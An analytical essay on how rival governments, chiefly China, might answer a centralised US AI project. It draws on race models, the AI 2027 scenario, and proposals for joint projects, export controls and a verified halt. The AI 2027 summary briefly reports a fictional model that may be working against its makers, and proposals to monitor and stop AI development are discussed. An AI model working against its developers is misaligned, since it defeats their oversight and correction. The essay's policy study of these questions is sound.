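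In this dispute China answered a restriction by threatening restrictions of its own and by bargaining, and it did not publicly announce that it would pool its developers. A slower response could still follow, since the Soviet Union took years to answer the Manhattan Project and did so in secret. Still, the dispute suggests that American advocates of a longer lead should consider whether chip controls, as well as mergers, might provoke China.

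### The summits of September and November

While they competed over chips, the two governments began to talk about AI. At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control, according to the state news agency's account in Global Times.

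Back in Washington the next day, Trump said super intelligence "may be too super" and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would cover, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent was a little more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

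Bessent's version would reduce the danger that an automated system starts or widens a war, if both sides kept to it. It would not limit how capable either country's models become or who controls them. A government could merge all its AI companies, build a superintelligence and keep a human in charge of every missile without breaking such a promise. The promise would do little to reassure a rival who feared a decisive strategic advantage, because a person who wanted to dominate the world could approve each decision.

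Trump's wider position on international rules has not softened much. On the day he met Xi, he told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He seems more willing to make arrangements with Xi personally than to accept an international body. Such arrangements are quick to make but may not outlast the two men's good relations or Trump's term, which has about two years left.

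The talks are weak evidence that China has decided not to race, because a government can negotiate while secretly building, as Stalin did in 1946. But they come at a better time than the Baruch Plan, which was proposed after one side had already won the race. In late 2026 neither government had publicly committed to a centralised AGI project, so each could still promise not to start one and would not have to shut anything down to keep that promise.

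The next official statement of American intentions will probably be the Super Intelligence Force's report on the role of the federal government. The force's charter leaves most of the responsibility with industry, so the force will probably not recommend a merger. If it did, China would have an American plan for centralisation to respond to, not just a comparison with the Manhattan Project.

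## When a rival answers: race models and the AI 2027 scenario

If the Super Intelligence Force did recommend merging the American companies, China's leaders would have to decide whether to merge their own. They could estimate fairly well how much money a merger would take, how much disruption it would cause, and how much competition among their companies would be lost, but they could only guess how much danger it would reduce. A government in this position should merge its companies if the loss it expects to avoid outweighs these drawbacks and no other response would serve it better.

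### The decision to answer

A rival government avoids a large loss by centralising its own AI development only if it can detect the first project, sees it as a threat and can gather enough compute before the leader finishes. Centralising is bearable only if the government can direct its own companies. Even then, it may have a cheaper or safer reply, such as theft or bargaining.

This example uses invented numbers to show how these conditions work together. Country B's leaders know for certain that country A has merged its developers. They think there is a 50 per cent chance that A wants to dominate B with superintelligence. If A does, they think it has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding if B's companies stay separate and a 20 per cent chance if B merges them. B would lose 1,000 units if A dominated it and 60 units by merging its companies.

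Expected loss avoided = 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.20) × 1,000 = 100

B comes out 40 units ahead, so it merges. Each later row of the table changes one condition and keeps the others the same. For now, A is harmless unless it has merged.

| What changes | Loss avoided | Cost | B's decision | Where the decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | Merge | |
| B is only 50% sure that A has merged | 50 | 60 | Stay separate | 60% sure |
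| B sees a 25% chance that A wants to dominate | 50 | 60 | Stay separate | 30% |
| B is short of chips, so merging cuts A's chance only to 30% | 50 | 60 | Stay separate | 28% |
| B's companies resist, which doubles the cost | 100 | 120 | Stay separate | A cost of 100 |
| Stealing A's models would cut A's chance to 25% for 10 units | 75 | 10 | Steal instead | A theft cost of 35 |

B could also combine the theft with a merger. The merger would be worth its cost if it cut A's chance from 25 to 10 per cent, which would avoid another 75 units of loss, but not if it cut the chance only to 15 per cent.

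In reality, A's companies may be dangerous even before they merge. Suppose B thought they had a 25 per cent chance of success while separate, and that merging its own companies would have cut this to 15 per cent. B's merger would then have avoided a loss of 50, too little to justify it, so A's merger is what changes B's mind. But if B could have cut the chance to 10 per cent, it should have merged already, whatever A did. A's merger therefore makes the most difference to a rival that is close to centralising but not yet willing.

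China may have been in that position. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz writes that in early 2025 China did not seem particularly eager to race for an AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Like Todd, he thinks an American project might change that. He also doubts that the United States could gain such an advantage soon, since it failed to win in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite being far more powerful than its opponents. But B acts on its own estimate of A's chances, which may be wrong. Two governments could each build a centralised project because they fear the other will gain a decisive advantage, even if neither could.

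That estimate could also change quickly. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that more money does little for a scientific problem until researchers can divide it into parts and work on them in parallel. Spending 40 per cent of American national income on nuclear physics in 1932 would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935. By 1942 the remaining problems were clear enough for a huge engineering project. They call the equivalent stage for AGI a "runway". Levin and Maas expect governments that support cooperation to change course rather suddenly once those governments believe they have reached the runway.

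A government can also be wrong about this, as Levin and Maas think DARPA was with Strategic Computing in 1983. A mistaken project could still provoke a rival to respond, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did.

Their financial benchmark is out of date. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of American national income at their peak, which Levin and Maas convert to roughly $80 billion a year. Private investors put more than that into American AI in 2024. A government that centralised now would be taking over a rapid build-up that companies had already begun, so a rival watching for a sudden rise in spending might find it harder to notice the change.

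### Racing to the Precipice

A race between two projects might be either more or less reckless than one among several companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, every team suffers a disaster.

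A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 point to a team's score, so when μ is large, a careless team can rarely overtake a much more skilled one.

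Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

1. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and a rival's success is worth *e* less.
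3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.
4. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, and *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety, and a greater role for skill means more. With μ set at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

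| What the teams know | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% |

If μ is 1 instead of 2, the chance of disaster in the two-team race with full enmity rises sharply, to between 50 and 67 per cent.

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a dangerous winner emerges only when every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can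 even reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Two national projects would usually be preferable to many companies under their model, as under the earlier comparison with drawing balls from an urn.

### When the home teams merge and the foreign team grows

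Armstrong and colleagues' model treats American and Chinese competitors as the same kind of rival, since it gives every pair of teams equal enmity and draws every team's capability from the same range. But an American company would presumably mind losing to another American company less than losing to China, and a merger may make the Chinese team stronger.

Their reasoning about public capabilities can extend to this case. Suppose the leader is ahead of a rival by a gap, Δ, and chooses safety *s*. The rival can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival therefore holds back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to overtake it. If the leader has several rivals, the limit is the smallest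 Δ/*e* among them.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the leading American company is 0.2 ahead of the next one in capability, with an enmity of 0.4 between them, and 0.6 ahead of China, with an enmity of 1. Suppose also that a merger adds 0.1 to the leader's capability.

| Case | Limit set by the American rival | Limit set by China | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
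| No merger | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.6 / 1 = 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Merger, no Chinese response | None | 0.7 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Merger, China gains 0.2 | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Merger, China gains 0.4 | None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |

The merger removes the domestic race, which had limited safety more than the race with China did. If China then gains between 0.1 and 0.2, the American lead over China is smaller than before the merger, but the leader still has room for more safety. Centralising can therefore shrink the lead and still reduce the risk of disaster. If China gains more than 0.2, the race is more dangerous than it was with separate companies.

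The result depends on whether the leader was under more pressure from domestic or foreign rivals. If American companies cut corners on safety mainly because of each other, merging them helps a good deal. If they are far apart in capability and mostly worried about China, merging them removes little pressure, and even a modest Chinese response could leave everyone less safe.

### What rivals know and how far apart they are

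In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. The leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if *m* is 6.

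More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises the chance of victory by more. When rivals' capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, with fairly high enmity, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two when decisiveness, *m*, is about 6. AI research whose results depended on unpredictable ideas would have a low *m*, while a race to build the largest data centre with known methods would have a high one.

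They illustrate this with two Cold War examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and give way, but he never proved the claim, and they began a rapid build-up instead. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, did prove a Soviet lead, but the lead was small, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months.

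Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast these races with two calmer cases. One is the many states that have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and know they are far behind the nuclear powers. The other is South Africa's secret bomb programme, which didn't set off a race. They use South Africa as their example of a small gap, which is odd for a country so far behind the superpowers. One case for each combination of gap and secrecy is enough to illustrate the model but not to test it. The missile case is still useful because a boast and poor intelligence led to a response far larger than the real threat.

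*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can either deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its risks better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state deploys early only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If the states are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it deploys early while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

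The second case would weaken the argument for a longer lead. China could be such a gambler, since it is hostile enough to the idea of American dominance and capable enough in AI. A merger that left it further behind but still within reach might make it more reckless. An answering project that closed the gap might make it more careful, because it would no longer need to gamble. This is the opposite of the four-row example above, where a stronger rival forces the leader to hurry. Nobody knows which pressure would be stronger between real AI projects, so a small lead isn't necessarily more dangerous than a large one.

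Stafford and colleagues also warn that making a technology safer can lead states to pursue its riskiest forms, which they had been avoiding. This cancels some of the benefit or even increases the total risk.

All three models depend heavily on the assumption that the first state to succeed wins a prize large enough to justify the danger. If AI gives the leading state a series of modest advantages that others can copy, a state that falls behind has less reason to gamble. The models also assume that governments understand the shared risk. A government that dismissed an AI disaster as science fiction would take few precautions even if it had no rival.

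In the simpler models, only the winner can cause a disaster. This is doubtful for AI because the project in second place may also run dangerous experiments. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption. In their formula, safety is 45 per cent lower when both states matter equally to overall safety than when only the winner matters. This result applies when neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, unless the states would have chosen full safety anyway. Safety falls because a state that takes more care slows only itself but shares the benefit with its rival.

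Finally, the models start with the racers already in place, and none includes a government deciding whether to merge its companies because another government has done so. They can help compare the dangers of a race before and after a rival centralises in response, but they cannot predict whether the rival will do so.

### China centralises first in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), does describe such decisions, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and published the scenario in April 2025 as a best guess, not a recommendation. They invented a leading American developer, OpenBrain, and a leading Chinese one, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real companies.

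In the scenario, China centralises first because it is behind. By mid-2026 it has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is around six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader has always distrusted software companies, but hawks in the party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalise AI research. Companies first share ideas, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. A new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant receives more than 80 per cent of the country's new AI chips.

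In AI 2027, the collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, or about 6 per cent of the world's. Centralising the rest takes time, even for a government that can command its companies. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors note that much of it runs services such as social-media recommendations or sits in many small clusters, and that some companies don't want to give up chips they have already ordered.

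China is responding to the progress of American companies and to its own shortage of chips. Its project does not answer an American one, because the United States has not centralised its AI development. Under the decision rule, the separate American companies have already made the danger large enough to justify centralising, so an American promise not to centralise might not have changed China's decision.

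Pooling chips does not close the gap, so in February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The thieves copy about 4 per cent of the file from each of roughly 25 servers and finish in under two hours. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little serious damage because China has cut the new data centre off from outside networks.

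By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, down from six. But AI now does most of the research, and OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress 25 times as fast as people alone could, up from 10 times in June. At those speeds, two months of its work equals 20 to 50 months of progress by people alone. DeepCent is moving only 10 times as fast as people alone could. The gap in capability may therefore have grown even though the lead in months has shrunk, and a government that measured its lead only in months could badly misjudge it.

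The theft also makes it hard to say what centralisation achieved. DeepCent needed a large pool of chips to run the stolen model, and the secure site protected it from retaliation. But the scenario has no version in which China centralises without stealing anything, or steals the weights and leaves its companies separate, so it doesn't show how much of the lost lead came from the merger.

### The American debate in the scenario

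Shortly before the theft, someone in the White House suggests nationalising OpenBrain. Other officials think this is premature, and the president's advisers from the technology industry warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president settles for stricter security requirements in OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department. After the theft, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team.

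By August the government has a more drastic backup plan, under which it could use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if the American lead is in danger.

| August 2027 in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 20% of world compute | 10% | 2 to 1 |
| If the government uses its plan | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |

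American companies together already have 70 per cent of the world's compute. The plan would move their chips to the company that can make the best use of them, without adding to the country's total. According to the notes, this could become a political and legal nightmare if the other chief executives resisted, though the government might win them over with a share in the project. China's leaders can give such an order much more easily, which is one reason they centralise a year earlier.

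In October, a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. The government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. Some researchers want to stop using the model, but their opponents answer that DeepCent is only two months behind. AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on. In the other, it slows down and the United States combines its leading projects.

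This order of events reverses the usual objection, because a Chinese merger and a Chinese theft push the United States towards a merger in response. An American government worried about overshoot would then have to decide whether the benefits of responding outweighed the drawbacks, using the same rule that applied to country B.

### The scenario and the record

By December 2026, the Chinese part of the scenario had not happened, at least publicly. China's leading developers still competed, and the government had not announced one central site for most of the country's new chips. In the scenario, China relies on about a million legally imported chips, many of them models such as Nvidia's H20. In reality, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the summer of 2025.

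In a post about two possible futures for AI in 2028, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American models through talent, loopholes in export controls and "distillation attacks", which copy what American models can do. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and supports the controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. If the explanation is right, it may help explain why China has not merged its laboratories, because a government has less to gain from forcing companies together when they can keep up separately by easier means.

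The missed date does not refute the scenario. Its authors said in November 2025 that, when they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and their median estimates were somewhat later. A Chinese merger could still happen in 2028 for the reasons the scenario gives. Companies could also be cooperating in secret, which would be hard to see from outside in the early stages, when they share only ideas.

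But AI 2027 isn't evidence that China will centralise. The tabletop exercises record what players thought governments might do, and the story reflects choices about which possibilities to include. A detailed story can also seem more probable than it is. If it depended on five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 17 per cent chance.

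## Joint projects and reassurances meant to prevent an answer

A rival centralises only if it detects the first project, feels threatened by it, and can respond without too great a sacrifice. Some planners would keep a single large project but share it among several countries, so that fewer governments have reason to fear it. Others would forgo a single project and try to remove one of these conditions another way.

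### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a shared project in unusual detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), and includes a draft treaty. He wants a coalition of democracies to have a monopoly on AGI, at least briefly, so that the coalition can slow development at dangerous moments. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling the superintelligence that might follow. He calls the plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

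His model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, which could have built the network alone, signed interim agreements in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The US government thought a shared system would win more goodwill in developing countries during the Cold War. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, so the United States started with 60.1 per cent, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, so the United States had to win some European support for them. The network covered every continent by 1969. The Americans had promised to renegotiate in return for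 early control, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped their share at 40 per cent.

MacAskill's proposed founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what principles it follows and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

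The founders' agreement matters because the United States could reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. Companies could buy some of the remaining equity but could not vote. If they bought all 23 per cent on offer, the United States would hold 52 of at most 77 voting shares, or at least 67.5 per cent, and only the other founders could then restrain it. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out their agreement and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

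He adds some physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project once it has AGI. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its model weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

The project would maintain its monopoly by limiting what others could train. Members could not train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations, ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's order, unless the project approved the run and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI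 sooner, because he thinks control over the pace is worth more than the lost time.

### What outsiders would receive

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they stayed below the training limit and did not attack the project's members. They would get cheap access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

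MacAskill assumes Washington would refuse China a founding seat, but he would encourage China to join later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China's entry easier, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei".

The offer is less generous to China than it sounds. The plan reserves 10 per cent of the equity for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. With about a sixth of the world's people, China would receive a little under 1 per cent. As a member it could buy more, but even holding the whole 23 per cent would not let it block a major decision. It would also have to keep its own companies below the limit or ask a body with an American majority for permission to exceed it.

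### Would China see a difference?

Beijing may see a coalition in which Washington holds most of the votes as an American project with foreign investors, and the coalition would be better supplied than a purely American project. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies tries to get clearly ahead in powerful AI, argues that if the United States fights China in an AGI race, "the only winners will be machines".

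MacAskill acknowledges that his coalition is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. He still prefers the coalition because he considers it more feasible and because a UN project could stall in the Security Council.

Intelsat's history is only slightly reassuring. The Soviet Union responded in 1971 with its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, which stayed small. But Soviet communications satellite technology was behind, and most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so Moscow had little reason to build an international network and would have struggled to compete. Telephone satellites also could not be used to disarm the Soviet Union. A country that expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage has a much stronger reason to build its own.

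Forethought's papers give several replies to the objection. The simplest is that outsiders would lose valuable benefits by racing. In the earlier invented example, country B came out 40 units ahead by merging its companies, so it would keep them separate if merging meant losing benefits worth more than 40. If B saw only an even chance that the coalition would keep its word, the benefits would have to be worth more than 80. MacAskill also asks that B's companies stop training frontier models without permission, and China would probably want a great deal in return for that.

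A more basic weakness of the promise to respect sovereignty is that the coalition would make it before AGI and might be strong enough to break it afterwards. Forethought's Intelsat paper leaves open whether anyone could enforce such commitments once a member had a decisive strategic advantage. The split weights and shutdown switches protect the founders from the United States, but outsiders could not use them. A shutdown switch in Beijing would make the promise far more convincing, though the United States would almost certainly refuse it.

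Another reply is to narrow the monopoly. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes restricting only large training runs aimed at AI that could automate AI research or chip design, or produce something potentially catastrophic such as an engineered pathogen. Companies everywhere could still build advanced systems for cancer screening, forecasting or negotiating treaties. Outsiders would share in more of the progress, feel less left out and have more to lose from a confrontation.

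This would weaken the commercial motive for a rival project, but it would weaken the military motive much less, because a government afraid of domination would still lack automated AI research, the capability it feared most. Permitted and prohibited models would also be hard to separate, because coding agents that write ordinary software can help with AI research too. Forethought itself warns that others might turn permitted models into prohibited ones with further training.

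Forethought's note on AGI and world government gives a harder-edged reply. A coalition could include the whole chip supply chain, and every country that joined would be one fewer potential adversary. This would make a rival project harder to build rather than less attractive. As Forethought recognises, outsiders who expect the project to become a world government are more likely to steal its weights, neglect safety or bomb its data centres. The benefits and guarantees are meant to prevent this, so they have to work even if China is too weak to build a competitor.

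Another idea is to postpone the hardest questions until the danger is clear. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises a proposal for the United States to pause frontier development for one month when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, and to invite other countries to draft treaties. A pause that outsiders could verify would be better evidence of restraint than a promise. But a month is very little time to draft treaties. Intelsat's interim agreements took two years from the American law that authorised them, and the signatories were allies.

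### An allied partnership led by Washington

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay part of the cost and receive different levels of access and work, while the US government stays in charge. He admits the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

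The partnership would begin with one pilot training run. If that went well, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else until the next generation arrived. Private developers could then join, or work with smaller or older models. The number of frontier projects in the West might fall from about four to one without any government having to ban private research.

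| | MacAskill's project | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The United States has 52% of the equity, but needs other founders for major decisions | The United States decides, and allies can object or leave |
| Data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Probably all in the United States, under American security |
| Taiwan | Not a founder | A partner from the start |
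| China | Can join, but not as a founder | Cannot join, but may receive information and inspect |
| Other developers | Need permission for the largest training runs | Wait for the newest chips |

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resistance to misuse, second to the national project for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his judgements and depend on his arguments, not on measurements.

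A rival may fear that one leader will secretly decide to use advanced AI against it. Belfield thinks a joint project would make this harder because the leader would have to persuade allies and companies to go along. The partners would also need to know when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. The project could share some of that information, and edited safety tests, with rivals.

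Sharing this evidence could correct a mistaken belief that the project is close to a breakthrough, but it would not restrain an American government that already had the finished model. If the data centres are in the United States and the allies have no vote, the allies' main protection is to leave, and that may be too late once the model is finished. MacAskill's split weights would restrain the American government more, which makes them harder for it to accept. Belfield recognises that China could feel threatened by his project, and making Taiwan a partner could easily add to the alarm.

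Belfield also warns that if Washington insisted on going alone, its allies might build a joint project without it. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, inspired by CERN, Europe's shared physics laboratory. He thinks this could be the start of such a project. Even an unsuccessful one could slow the Americans relative to China if it kept scarce equipment and people from them.

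The warning has a precedent, since Britain built its own bomb after the McMahon Act shut it out of American nuclear work. But Japan and South Korea depend on American forces for their defence, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France would replace that protection. He expects the allies to prefer joining the American project and to use the alternative mainly as a bargaining threat.

### What the middle powers had begun

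By late 2026 several of these allies were pooling money and computers, though on a far smaller scale than Belfield describes. Early that year the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* urged the European Union to start a club with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea to share the cost of frontier AI. The United States and China together had about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from all other countries. The club would invest partly in different technical methods, since it probably could not match American spending.

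The think tank does cite concentration as a reason, but it means concentration in both superpowers. It warns that either could coerce a country that depends on it for AI, and says the United States had already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

The American government gave its allies a better reason to worry in June 2026, when Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security. The G7 leaders then discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, and the European Commission was already planning "gigafactories" to give Europe its own computing power. *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay written in response to the restriction, goes further and argues that if frontier AI is decisive and American policy is this volatile,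 a country that wants to be independent needs its own frontier system, whatever it costs. The essay still favours negotiating secure access, and points out that the middle powers have spent years failing to get near the frontier.

Later in the year, Canada joined the European network of shared supercomputers, which has 14 machines and 19 "AI factories", as BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports. The Canadian government also promised up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars for Cohere, a Canadian developer that was merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. According to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada would not wait for the future of AI to be decided "by those we don't know or by whom we don't trust".

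Neither step creates a centralised project. Researchers and businesses apply to use the supercomputers, much as ESPRIT's participants applied for European money in the 1980s. Cohere is one company, and its investors include Nvidia, so it is hardly independent of American technology. But the United States had not merged its companies when these allies acted. Control over who may use the best models was enough to make them want alternatives. Guaranteeing allies access might therefore do more to prevent an allied AGI project than giving them a minority of votes in an American one.

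### Separate developers and quiet governments

A government can also avoid provoking a rival by leaving its developers separate and regulating them. Belfield describes how such rules could grow, with companies first notifying the government of large training runs and later needing its approval. Independent testers would examine models before release, and auditors would check data centres for unreported runs.

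This removes the most conspicuous sign of a bid for dominance, because there is no merger for a rival to detect. Barnett and Scher's ratings of four possible policies support the idea that it would be less provocative, though those ratings are judgements too.

| Policy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
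| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Verified halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Barnett and Scher think light regulation carries as much risk of losing control of AI as a national project does, and more risk of misuse, because companies would keep racing and dangerous models would spread. Belfield's rules are stricter than this light regulation and could reduce both risks while slowing development somewhat. His policy could still fail if China found the separate companies threatening enough to centralise in response, as it does in AI 2027. It could also fail if one company pulled far ahead and the government took it over in an emergency. Barnett and Scher doubt that light regulation can last, because they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains strategic importance.

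A government that wants more influence could seek it without an announcement or any talk of dominance or Manhattan Projects. It could help companies protect their weights and test their models, and it could buy their services. Benjamin Todd's advice to stay quiet supports this approach. Modest involvement reduces the threat a rival sees. Its main drawback is that the government gives up some of the speed or authority it might gain from a merger.

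A low profile is safest when the government has little to hide. Belfield recalls that the US government hid the Manhattan Project's funding from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. A secret AI project would escape democratic control in the same way, and a rival that discovered it would have good reason to assume the worst. Belfield also thinks secrecy limited debate and so contributed to American panics over imaginary Soviet leads in bombers and missiles.

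### Chips as a limit on the answer

Export controls are meant to limit the rival's ability to respond. In the example of country B, a chip shortage was enough to make a merger not worthwhile. The chip trade is easier to control than most. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

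The controls fail if the shortage makes pooling chips more valuable. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips and each of five companies has 30,000. No company could do the run alone, but a merged project would have 150,000 chips, which is enough. If controls cut each company to 15,000, the merged project would have only 75,000, which is too few. Moderately tight controls could therefore encourage the merger they were meant to prevent. Very tight controls might make a merger pointless, at least until China made enough chips itself or found methods that needed fewer.

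Export controls also have drawbacks beyond lost sales. China threatened countermeasures in response to the restrictions of November 2026, and a rival that cannot compete has more reason to consider sabotage. It is also hard to judge whether the controls are working, because their goal is unclear. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about it. Slowing the Chinese army may require different controls from stopping a Chinese AGI project.

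Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could import the best chips if an international agency certified its regulation of frontier AI. China would then gain something from restraint, which it would not under a flat ban. But if China later broke the agreement, it could use the imported chips for a centralised project of its own, so the inspectors would need to know where the chips were.

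### A verified halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favours an agreement to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep the safe AI applications they already have. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch" now, meaning the ability to monitor and stop AI development, even if those governments disagree about when to use it.

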